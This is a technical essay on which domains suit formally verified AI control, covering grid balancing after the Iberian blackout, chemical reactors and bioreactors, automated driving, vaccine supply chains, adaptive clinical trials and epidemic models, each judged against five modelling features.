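The automatic defences worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation. When the frequency falls, the defences disconnect customers to bring demand back into line with supply. But when the voltage is too high, disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. EPRI notes that such schemes sometimes make overvoltage worse.

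Shutting down the grid is not safe for its users. Disconnection protects transformers and generators, but the 28 April blackout halted trains and disrupted traffic signals and telecommunications. Some areas of Spain waited up to 16 hours for power. Engineers failed to restart several regions independently and had to bring in power from neighbouring ones. An AI system that balances the grid can hand control back to human operators, but human operators using existing tools were already in control when the blackout happened.

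### Guarantees a grid could support

Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem in the Iberian blackout was voltage control, not renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects a popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia (energy stored in rotating machines). In the expert panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe, but more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

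Using data gathered after the collapse, engineers could simulate it well enough to test competing explanations. Epidemiologists can seldom test explanations of an epidemic as convincingly. To predict the collapse, engineers would have needed the same data in advance, including protection settings that differed from the rules.

The specification matters here too. A proof that frequency stays within limits after the loss of any one power station would not have helped anyone foresee the failure, because the frequency fell only in the last few seconds. By then the grid had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts in just over a minute, far more than the 1 gigawatt in the earlier example.

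The voltage records had contained warnings. The panel found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, and EPRI describes frequent earlier disconnections in Spain because of overvoltage. At about 11:05 on the day itself, two railway transformers in Zaragoza disconnected during a rise in voltage, which Red Eléctrica later called a prelude. The panel now recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day, which amounts to treating each one as evidence of model error.

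Its other recommendations would make the grid both safer and easier to model. Solar and wind plants would counteract rises in voltage, shunt reactors would switch automatically, and Spain would keep to the European limit of 420 kilovolts. In the example where plants start disconnecting at 435 kilovolts, that limit leaves a margin of 15 kilovolts. But the recommendations are voluntary, and a modeller cannot rely on any of them until operators have carried them out.

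A guarantee for one street is more realistic than one for a country. The University of Oxford announced that its SAGEflex team would develop safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform for local coordination of this kind. ARIA's programme page lists no results from the project. A successful guarantee for one street would still have to account for the combined effect of many streets. On 28 April, for example, rooftop systems too small for the operator to monitor added up to hundreds of megawatts.

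### A chemical reactor

Process plants are easier to isolate from the outside world. Suppose a vessel holds 1,000 kilograms of liquid at 60°C, and heating the liquid by 1 degree takes 4,000 kilojoules. An AI system feeds in a reagent that releases 2,000 kilojoules per kilogram as it reacts. The specification is that the temperature never exceeds 90°C, even if the cooling fails.

The speed of the reaction follows a fitted relation, but the proof does not need it. However fast the reagent reacts, each kilogram can heat the vessel by at most half a degree. If T is the temperature and R is the mass of reagent that has not yet reacted, the vessel is safe as long as

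T + 0.5R ≤ 90.

At 60°C the AI system may therefore let up to 60 kilograms of unreacted reagent build up. (The formula ignores the reagent's own mass, which would only reduce the rise in temperature if the reagent is no hotter than the vessel.)

No instrument measures R directly, but the operator can calculate it from an energy balance. Suppose the system has fed in 100 kilograms of reagent while the vessel stayed at 60°C, and the cooling water has carried away 140,000 kilojoules. That much heat means 70 kilograms have reacted, so R is 30 kilograms. If the heat measurement is 10% too high, R is about 36 kilograms, which is still within the limit.

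Stopping the feed is a safe fallback from every state the inequality permits, because the inequality allows for all the remaining reagent reacting without cooling. The guarantee fails if the model omits a source of heat. If the solvent starts to decompose at 85°C, for instance, the reaction could take the vessel to that temperature and the decomposition could take it past 90°C. Chemists can test a small sample for this before the plant runs, but nobody can sample an economy or a motorway in the same way.

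### A bioreactor

Many modern medicines come from living cells grown in tanks. ARIA's 2024 list of candidates includes monitoring and tuning these bioreactors, with monoclonal antibodies as an example. Mass balances hold as exactly in a bioreactor as in a chemical reactor, but they determine much less of the bioreactor's behavior.

Glucose is 40% carbon by mass, and dried cells are about half carbon. If glucose is the only source of carbon, 10 grams can never produce more than 8 grams of dried cells. In practice, cells burn much of their glucose for energy and turn some of it into waste, so the actual yield is far lower and can't be calculated from carbon content alone.

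To predict growth, engineers use relations fitted to experiments. The best known is the Monod equation,

growth rate = m × S / (K + S),

where S is the concentration of a nutrient, m is the maximum growth rate and K is the concentration at which cells grow at half that rate. The equation fits many cultures well, but no conservation law implies it, and m and K can change with the type of cell, the temperature and the age of the culture.

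Errors in a growth rate compound. In five days, a culture grows to 32 times its original size if its cells double every 24 hours, and to 64 times if they double every 20 hours, so a four-hour error in the doubling time makes the prediction wrong by a factor of two. With daily measurements, each prediction only has to cover one day, and the same error makes it wrong by only 15%.

Some measurements arrive too late for control. Probes measure temperature, acidity and dissolved oxygen continuously, but engineers often count living cells in a sample taken once a day, or estimate the number from an electrical signal calibrated against such samples. An antibody's quality depends partly on the sugars that the cells attach to it, and laboratory tests for this can take days, by which time the cells may have made the whole batch.

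Stopping is also less useful. Suppose each litre of a dense cell culture contains 0.1 millimoles of dissolved oxygen and its cells use 3 millimoles an hour. If the air supply stops, the oxygen runs out in two minutes. The factory's workers are in no danger, but the batch may be lost.

So whether the bioreactor is a good candidate depends on the specification. Proving that the culture always thrives would require a reliable model of living cells, while proving that no batch leaves the factory without passing its tests requires only a locked valve and correct records. Throwing the batch away is a safe fallback for patients as long as they have another supply. The guarantee about testing covers only the defects that the tests can detect.

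Wastewater plants, which ARIA lists with water systems, often combine both kinds of process. Simple balances describe the pumps and tanks, but bacteria break down the sewage. The operator also cannot discard a bad batch, because more sewage keeps arriving.

ARIA's call gives no accuracy figures for process models, and its programme page reports no trial in a process plant. The case for chemical reactors therefore depends on the energy balance and on the engineer's ability to find every source of heat.

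### Driving on public roads

ARIA's list includes railway signals, bus routing and robots in human environments, but not automated driving. Automated driving is still a useful comparison because developers have worked on it for years and its failures are easy to understand.

Engineers know how a car moves, but its stopping distance depends on how well the tyres grip the road. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour) needs 56 metres to stop on a dry road if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 90 metres on a wet road where it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and 450 metres on ice where it brakes at 1. Grip has to be estimated from data, and the car cannot measure it fully before the tyres reach the surface. A modeller can assume poor grip whenever the weather makes it possible, but the car then has to drive more slowly.

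Other drivers are harder to model. The following-distance rule works only if they stay within its assumed limits and the automated car locates them accurately.

### Perception as a modelling problem

The water tank's gauge has a simple error model, in which the reading is within 2 cubic metres of the true volume. A camera instead produces millions of pixel values, from which a neural network has to infer the distance to a pedestrian.

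To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, a verifier would need a formal description of every image that contains one. Nobody can write that description, because it would have to include people in wheelchairs, in costumes, behind umbrellas and half hidden by vans, in every kind of light. This is why developers train the network on labelled examples.

Verification tools can prove something narrower. For a given photograph, they may be able to show that no combination of brightness changes of up to 1% per pixel alters the network's answer. The proof covers an astronomical number of images, but they all look the same to a human, and it doesn't extend to a photograph of a different pedestrian.

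A modeller can instead put the detector's desired performance into the world model as an assumption. For example, the model might assume that the detector reports every person within 60 metres in at most half a second and gives the distance to within 1 metre. A car at 21 metres per second covers 10.5 metres in that half second. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 44.1 metres before stopping. Adding 1 metre for the distance error brings the total to 55.6 metres, so the car can stop for anyone standing in its path 60 metres ahead. At 25 metres per second it would need 76 metres, and the proof would fail.

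The arithmetic is easy, and the only difficulty is the assumption about the detector. A gauge error of 2 cubic metres leaves the tank's volume in a known range, but a missed pedestrian could be anywhere. If the model sets no limit on the detector's misses, a person might be in front of the car at any moment, so the car is safe only when parked.

Test driving can put an upper bound on how often misses happen, but it takes a great many miles. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wants to show that the car causes fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles needs about 300 million miles without one. A thousand cars driving day and night at 40 miles an hour would take about ten months to cover that distance, and any change to the network would restart the count.

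Redundant sensors reduce the burden only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 100 million. But if one camera miss in a hundred comes from thick fog that also blinds the scanner, they both miss about one person in a million, a hundred times as many. Errors in repeated images from one camera can also share a cause. A network that fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume may fail in every frame.

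### When stopping needs perception too

A warehouse robot can stop and wait, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash it was trying to avoid. The car's fallback therefore usually has to include finding a safe place to stop. This requires working sensors, and a sensor failure may be what triggered the fallback.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the event as a side collision, so the taxi began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, but the software had misclassified this one.

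A partial remedy is for the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road its sensors have already shown to be clear. If the sensors fail, the car can still brake within that stretch. Somebody may step into it in the meantime, but the car relies on its last picture of the road only for the few seconds it takes to stop.

### Dickson's reference case

Dickson uses automated driving to test the claims made for formal verification, because the field relies heavily on machine learning, lives depend on it and companies have invested millions in it. He argues that if proofs about outcomes on the road were feasible, developers would already have some. He points out that cars come with no formal guarantee against crashing, and he describes their world models as rough approximations separated from the physical world by many layers of uncertainty.

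Existing proofs for public roads cover rules for the gap between cars, monitors that check a controller's commands, and limited properties of neural networks. The proofs about gaps and commands assume that the positions of other vehicles are known, either exactly or within a stated error. The proofs about networks cover small changes to particular images. None of these proofs shows, starting from the scene in front of the camera, that the car won't crash.

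His driving example is less persuasive as evidence about engineered systems in general. Driving requires perception and dealing with unpredictable strangers, and a chemical reactor presents neither difficulty. Its operator needs a thermometer and some flow meters, all with known measurement errors.

Railway operators gain a lot by avoiding perception altogether. An electric circuit in the track can detect a train without recognising its appearance, fences keep most people away, and a train that receives no permission to proceed can stop and stay stopped. A bus on a fenced private road could have some of the same advantages. Each of these measures replaces something a modeller would have to predict with something the operator controls, but they restrict the vehicle to routes with the necessary equipment.

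### The five features

The verdicts below apply to balancing a national grid, to process plants including bioreactors, and to automated driving on public roads. Most of the qualifications in the middle column are due to bioreactors. A simple chemical reactor on its own would have the first three features.

| Feature | Grid balancing | Process plants | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known laws or accounting identities | Has: circuit laws and conservation of energy govern the network, though demand needs a stated range | Partly has: mass and energy balances are exact, but cell growth follows fitted relations | Only appears to have: the laws describe how the car moves, not what appears in front of it |
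| Measurable state | Partly has: the main grid has good meters, but operators cannot see many small generators | Partly has: probes report temperature and flow at once, but cell counts and product quality come late | Only appears to have: cameras record plenty of data, but nobody can bound what the software misses |
| Bounded actions | Partly has: operators can limit each instruction, but a grid has no stopped state that is safe for its users | Has: valves and pumps limit every flow, though stopping a bioreactor may cost the batch | Partly has: brakes and steering have physical limits, but stopping in traffic can cause harm |
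| Existing simulator | Partly has: simulators are mature, but they often lack plants' true protection settings | Partly has: balances are easy to simulate, but engineers must refit growth models for new cells or conditions | Only appears to have: simulators reproduce the car well, but not every scene or every driver's reaction |
| Little strategic human behaviour | Only appears to have: most customers ignore the system, but power companies respond to prices and rules | Has: few people outside the plant can see its control rule or gain from it | Does not have: drivers can learn to take advantage of a cautious car |

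## Supply chains, clinical trials and epidemics

The stock in a warehouse, the odds in a randomised trial and the number of people in an epidemic follow exact equations. But whether a clinic runs out of vaccine, a drug helps a patient or a hospital fills up also depends on people or on biology. ARIA's 2024 list of candidates includes all three areas. This section covers ordering and delivering vaccines, adjusting a clinical trial while it runs, and advising a government on restrictions during an epidemic.

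### Stock records

Suppose an AI system orders vaccine for a clinic that must never run out. The clinic gives at most 5 doses a day and a delivery takes 6 days, so the system orders more when the stock falls to 30. Closing stock equals opening stock plus receipts minus doses used, so it takes one line to prove that 30 doses will last until the delivery. But the system relies on a record of the stock, and if the record shows 30 doses when the fridge holds 25, the clinic can run out a day before the delivery arrives.

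Shops' inventory records are often wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found errors in 65% of them. The average error was five units per product, or 35% of the average number on the shelf, according to *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025). This later study covered about 24,000 products in 11 British supermarkets and also found wrong records for about 65% of the products. The median error was four units where the shelf held more than the record showed and three where it held less.

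None of these figures sets an upper limit on the error. If the clinic could show that its record never overstates the stock by more than 10 doses, the AI system could order when the record shows 40 doses instead of 30, and the proof would hold again. A retailer would struggle to find such a limit, because most of the variation that DeHoratius and Raman measured was among similar products in the same store. Only 2.7% was between stores, and 26.4% was between product categories.

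The errors come from theft, spoilage, misplaced goods and mistakes at deliveries and checkouts. The software counts only what somebody scans, so a stolen pack is an unlisted flow, like the worn valve in the factory tank. Some errors also prevent their own discovery. Suppose a shop reorders a product when its record falls to 2, but the record shows 3 when the shelf is empty. Nobody can buy the product, so the record stays at 3 and the shop never reorders.

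A monitor can look for this by counting days without a sale. If a shop sells two packs a day on average, and customers arrive independently, the probability of three days without a sale is about 1 in 400, which justifies a check. For a product that sells once a week on average, the probability is 65%, so the same gap is almost no evidence of a problem.

Counting everything is more reliable, though staff can make new mistakes as they correct old ones. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of an American government supply facility in which the correction procedures caused about 80% of the discrepancies. In their field test, a full count raised a store's sales by about 11% over two months, and all of the increase came from products whose records had overstated the stock. The estimate comes from comparing two stores, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

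A clinic's stock records should be more accurate than a supermarket's because customers don't handle the stock. Rekik and colleagues expect errors in warehouses to differ from those in stores for this reason, although other researchers have found many errors in warehouses too. Vaccines are perishable, and records for perishable groceries had more errors than records for other groceries. But a nurse can count a few dozen doses every evening, so the AI system can start each day from a measured quantity.

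### The bullwhip effect

A supplier with perfect stock records still has to predict what its customers will order. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analysed why orders tend to vary more than sales, and why the variation grows at each step away from the final customer. This pattern is called the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble's managers noticed it in orders for nappies, which babies use at a steady rate.

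Suppose a shop, a wholesaler and a manufacturer each aim to hold twice the previous week's demand in stock. Demand has been 100 packs a week, and in week 2 the shop's sales rise to 110 and stay there. The shop replaces the 110 packs and adds 20 to its stock, so it orders 130. The wholesaler treats the 130 as its own demand and does the same calculation.

| Week | Shop's sales | Shop's order | Wholesaler's order | Manufacturer's order |
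|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

In one example, a 10% rise in sales nearly quadruples the manufacturer's order for materials, and a week later the order drops to zero, even though every stock balance is correct.

Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for a retailer that forecasts as well as possible. Let ρ be the correlation between one week's sales and the next, and L the number of weeks between order and delivery. If ρ is between 0 and 1, then

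variance of orders / variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1))(1 − ρ^(L+2)) / (1 − ρ).

With ρ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.75 for immediate delivery and 2.9 for a four-week wait. Researchers who ran earlier experiments had attributed the effect to players misjudging their own stock in a simulated supply chain. In the model of Lee and colleagues, everyone is rational, so a company could still produce the effect if it replaced its managers with an AI system that minimised the company's costs.

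The timing of orders makes the swings larger. ARIA's list includes distribution requirements planning, in which software works out what each warehouse should order. Companies often run this software once a month, on about the same date. If twenty shops each sell 100 packs a week and all order in the same week of the month, the supplier receives orders for 8,000 packs that week and none for the next three. If a different five shops ordered each week, the supplier would receive orders for 2,000 packs every week. An AI system that coordinated the dates could remove this part of the problem without forecasting demand.

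### Orders that buyers inflate

Buyers also order more than they need when they expect a shortage. Suppose two hospitals each need 60 doses and the manufacturer has 90, which it divides in proportion to orders. If both order 60, each gets 45. If the first orders 120 and the second 60, the first gets the 60 it needs and the second gets 30. The second hospital learns to order 120 as well, and each gets 45 again, but the manufacturer now has orders for 240 doses, twice the real need.

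Retailers were ordering more than they needed during shortages a century ago, according to a 1924 account quoted in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997) describes similar behavior when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, and managers could not tell which of them reflected real demand. When the rationing ended, many resellers cancelled their orders, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

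The supplier can instead ration scarce goods by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. Buyers then gain nothing by inflating their orders. But a hospital would receive too little during an outbreak, because its past use understates its present need.

Contracts can limit what buyers do. In one arrangement Lee and colleagues describe, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the forecast by up to 30%. After another four weeks it may change the revised figure by up to 15%, and the result is a binding order. A first forecast of 1,000 doses therefore leads to an order of between 595 and 1,495. A verifier can use that range if the supplier enforces the contract. However, the range is wide, and the buyer cannot adjust its order to anything that happens in the last ten weeks.

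### What a delivery plan can guarantee

Capacity and routing constraints depend much less on other people's decisions. Suppose an AI system sends a van with 200, 150 and 120 doses for three clinics. The van holds 500 doses, so the load of 470 fits. The three legs take at most 40, 30 and 35 minutes to drive, and each stop takes at most 10 minutes. The last doses are in a fridge within 135 minutes, so a cool box that stays cold for four hours is enough.

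A closed road could still make the drive longer than assumed. The fallback is to throw away any dose whose temperature logger shows it became too warm. This protects patients from spoiled vaccine but leaves the clinic with fewer doses.

The clinic can more easily guarantee that it won't run out of vaccine if it controls demand. If it vaccinates only by appointment and offers at most 5 appointments a day, it sets the limit used in the earlier proof itself instead of taking it from past data. The guarantee still depends on the supplier delivering. If the supplier can't, staff can cancel appointments so that nobody makes a wasted trip, but some people then go unvaccinated. ARIA wanted specifications for vaccine supply to reflect public health instead of profit, but a verifier can check limits on vans, fridges and appointments far more easily than whether a supply plan prevents disease.

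The ARIA-funded team at HASH has not yet established how much of this works in practice. In a June 2026 interview with ARIA, its leaders said that progress over the next year would mean moving from technical foundations to real-world applications.

### Six patients and a random draw

Clinical trials can provide a guarantee without a model of the disease. Suppose six patients have the same illness, and a computer picks three at random to receive a new drug. The treated patients recover in 4, 5 and 6 days, and the others in 8, 9 and 11.

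There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three patients from six, and the computer was equally likely to make each choice. If the drug had no effect on anyone, each patient would have recovered in the same number of days in either group, so the draw only decided which three recovery times belonged to the treated group. One of the 20 draws puts the three fastest recoveries there, so if the drug were useless, this result would occur with probability 1/20, or 5%.

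The argument works for any six different recovery times, even if the patients are unlike one another and nobody knows how the disease develops. In the report's terms, the world model is nondeterministic about the patients but exact about the draw, which the researchers control. R. A. Fisher used the same reasoning in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) to test whether a woman could tell if milk or tea was poured into a cup first.

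Larger trials allow much stronger evidence. With 20 patients, ten of them treated, there are 184,756 possible draws.

### Claims about patients

If regulators approve a drug only when its trial result would have a probability of 5% or less if the drug did nothing, they limit false positives to 5% of useless drugs. But more than 5% of the approved drugs may be useless. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and the trials detect 80 of those. About 45 of the 900 useless drugs also pass, so 45 of the 125 approvals, or 36%, are mistakes. That percentage depends on how many of the tested drugs work, and randomly assigning patients to treatments provides no information about that number.

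The test also doesn't show that the drug will help the next patient. Someone older, or with a second illness, may respond differently from everyone in the trial. Rare harms are even harder to assess. By the 3/n rule, if none of 3,000 treated patients has a particular side effect, the trial shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients of the same kind. The trial may also end before a slow side effect appears.

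Rules that protect the trial's own patients depend on biology in the same way. Suppose the researchers stop a trial if at least two of the first ten treated patients have a serious reaction. If each patient independently has a 30% chance of such a reaction to the drug, there is a 15% chance that at most one of the ten has it and the trial continues. If the reaction takes a year to develop, the rule may not stop the trial. A limit on the dose is much easier to enforce, but a dose within the limit can be harmful.

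### Dropout and unblinding

The calculation for six patients assumes that all six stay until the end. Suppose a larger trial tests a drug that has no effect on the illness, and 60 of the 100 patients in each group recover. The drug causes nausea, and 20 of the treated patients who are not recovering leave. Their departure makes the drug look effective, because 60 of the 80 remaining treated patients recover, or 75%, compared with 60% in the other group.

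The researchers can avoid this mistake by keeping all 100 patients in the calculation and treating the 20 missing outcomes as unknown. The number of treated patients who recovered is then somewhere between 60 and 80, a range that includes the number expected if the drug had no effect. This range is correct whatever the patients' reasons for leaving, but each missing patient widens it. If 20% of patients leave, the trial may fail to show that a useful drug works.

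Unblinding means patients or doctors learn who is getting the drug. Patients who know they are getting it may report less pain because they expect to feel better, and doctors may look after them more closely. The random draw still guarantees that the groups differed only by chance at the start, but a later difference may come from the drug, from expectations or from the extra care, and the arithmetic can't separate these effects. Expectations affect a blood test less than a pain score, though extra care could affect both.

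Doctors can bias a trial more if they can predict the next assignment. A doctor who thinks the drug is dangerous might wait to enrol a frail patient until the next place is in the untreated group. The outcomes would then no longer be independent of the draw, so the 1/20 would not apply. Researchers therefore keep the next assignment secret until the patient has joined.

### An AI system in charge of the trial

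ARIA's entry is "dynamic optimisation of clinical trials", which suggests an AI system that changes the trial as results arrive. One such change is to stop early. If the system analyses the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as any analysis is significant at the 5% level, a useless drug will appear effective in about 14% of large trials. Requiring significance at the 1% level in each of the five analyses keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%, however the analyses are related. A verifier can enforce this if the protocol fixes the number of analyses in advance.

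The system might also favor the treatment that has done better so far, for example by giving each new patient a 70% chance of receiving it. The 20 equally likely draws then no longer apply, but statisticians can keep every patient's outcome fixed, rerun the system's rule with fresh random numbers, and count how often it produces a result at least as extreme as the real one. The rule could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it runs exactly as it did in the trial. If the system sometimes chooses a treatment with certainty, those choices provide no evidence, so the protocol should set a minimum probability for each treatment.

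People who stand to gain from a positive result can still exploit a loose protocol. If a company measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one passes at the 5% significance level, a useless drug will appear to work about 40% of the time. The company must therefore register its main outcome before the trial starts.

ARIA has funded work in this area by Lindus, a company that runs clinical trials, according to the trade publisher Informa Connect. Lindus had earlier developed a machine-learning method that predicts whether a trial will end early. Such predictions could help an AI system propose trial designs, and a verifier could check each design's false-positive rate without relying on the predictions.

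### A fixed population and a fitted rate

Epidemic models commonly divide a population of N people into compartments. In the simplest version, S people are susceptible, I are infected and R have recovered or died. If nobody arrives, leaves or is born,

S + I + R = N.

Each new infection moves one person from S to I, and each recovery moves one from I to R. These counts are as exact as the water tank's. The model also needs a rule for how many people become infected, and the usual one is

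new infections per day = β × S × I / N,

where β is the transmission rate. It combines how many contacts people have with how easily the infection passes between them. No conservation law determines either quantity, so epidemiologists fit β to data.

Small errors in the transmission rate β cause large errors in the predicted growth of an epidemic. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 infections and 20% of infected people recover each day. Infections grow by about 5% per day if β is 0.25 per day, and by about 10% if β is 0.30.

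| Time from now | Infected if β = 0.25 | Infected if β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 142 | 201 |
| 2 weeks | 201 | 406 |
| 4 weeks | 406 | 1,640 |

A verifier could treat β as any value in a range, but a range wide enough to be cautious allows almost any outcome. Without any knowledge of β, the only limit is that no more than a million people can be infected, which is too high to be useful to a hospital with 500 beds.

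Delays make the fallback unreliable too. Suppose the specification is that patients never need more than those 500 beds, and new restrictions take ten days to stop the number of patients from growing. If that number grows at a rate of 0.10 per day, it multiplies by 2.7 in those ten days, so the government has to act by the time 184 beds are full. At 0.20 per day, it has to act by the time 68 are full. A government can set exact limits on its orders, but their effect depends on how far people comply.

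### Forecasts and fear

The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually large test of epidemic forecasts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths. About two thirds were more accurate than a simple baseline, which centred its forecast on the latest weekly figure. A combination of many teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Forecasts made 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as those made one week ahead.

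Deaths are relatively easy to forecast over short horizons because most people who will die next week are already infected. Even so, about a third of the models did not beat the baseline, and the results give no upper bound on the error at any horizon. They do support using forecasts to plan next week's staffing, where a hospital can correct its mistakes quickly.

Epidemics are hard to model partly because people respond to the danger. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile-phone data on visits to more than two million American businesses in the spring of 2020. They compared places in the same commuting area that had different legal restrictions. Visits fell by about 60%, but the restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. People began to stay away before the orders took effect, avoided crowded shops, and reacted strongly to the number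 of deaths reported in their county.

Shopping trips are only one source of infection, so the study does not measure β. But it is good evidence that contacts depend on perceived risk, which makes an epidemic forecast performative in the sense described earlier. A forecast of a terrible wave can keep people at home and so prove too high. A guarantee, by contrast, can fail because it reassures people. If the government announces that a verified plan will keep enough beds free, people may worry less and see more friends, and β may rise above the range assumed in the proof.

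### Decision support without a safety guarantee

An advocate of formal modelling can accept all this and still argue that epidemic models are worth building. For scientific models, ARIA's 2026 thesis aims at consistency and does not claim to certify autonomous control.

Consistency checks can catch serious mistakes. Suppose one team's model predicts a steady 2,000 infections a day, of which 2% lead to a hospital stay of ten days. That means 40 admissions a day and 400 occupied beds. If the hospital planners' model shows 250 beds for the same scenario, at least one model contains an error or the two use different assumptions. A program could find this conflict automatically, though it could not determine whether the prediction of 2,000 infections was correct. It could also find errors such as a weekly transmission rate in an equation that requires a daily one.

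A formal model can also compare some options without a good forecast. If a hospital can open 100 extra beds today or in two weeks, opening them today never leaves more patients without a bed during the wave than waiting does, whatever the transmission rate β. A verifier can prove this as long as the beds stay open and the choice does not affect infections. It remains uncertain whether 100 beds are enough, or whether the staff would do more good on another ward.

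The reply makes a convincing case for better epidemic models, which now often guide decisions without such checks. But it doesn't show that epidemics are suitable for an early demonstration of guaranteed safety, because a minister who follows a consistent model can still make decisions that overwhelm hospitals. The people who publish such a model would need to explain that they have verified its consistency, not the safety of the resulting decisions, since "formally verified" sounds like a promise about the outcome.

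### The five features

The verdicts below apply to vaccine ordering and delivery, clinical trials that an AI system adjusts, and advice on restrictions during an epidemic.

| Feature | Supply chains | Clinical trials | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known laws or accounting identities | Partly has: stock balances and vehicle capacities are exact, but orders depend on people's decisions | Partly has: random assignment gives exact probabilities, but a drug's effects depend on biology | Only appears to have: the compartments always add up, but the transmission rate is a fitted relation |
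| Measurable state | Only appears to have: every product has a stock record, but many records are wrong until someone counts | Partly has: researchers know every assignment, but patients drop out and some harms appear late | Does not have: many infections go unseen, and hospital figures lag behind them |
| Bounded actions | Has: operators can limit orders, loads and routes, though refusing an order may leave a clinic short | Has: a protocol can limit doses, assignment probabilities and the number of analyses | Partly has: a government can limit its orders, but not how people respond to them |
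| Existing simulator | Partly has: stock and routes are easy to simulate, but buyers' reactions are not | Partly has: a computer can rerun the assignments exactly, but cannot reliably predict a new drug's effects | Only appears to have: many models exist, but their errors grow with the horizon and have no known limit |
| Little strategic human behaviour | Does not have: buyers inflate orders when they expect rationing | Partly has: secret random assignment is hard to exploit, but sponsors gain from choosing favourable outcomes | Does not have: people change their contacts in response to risk, rules and forecasts |
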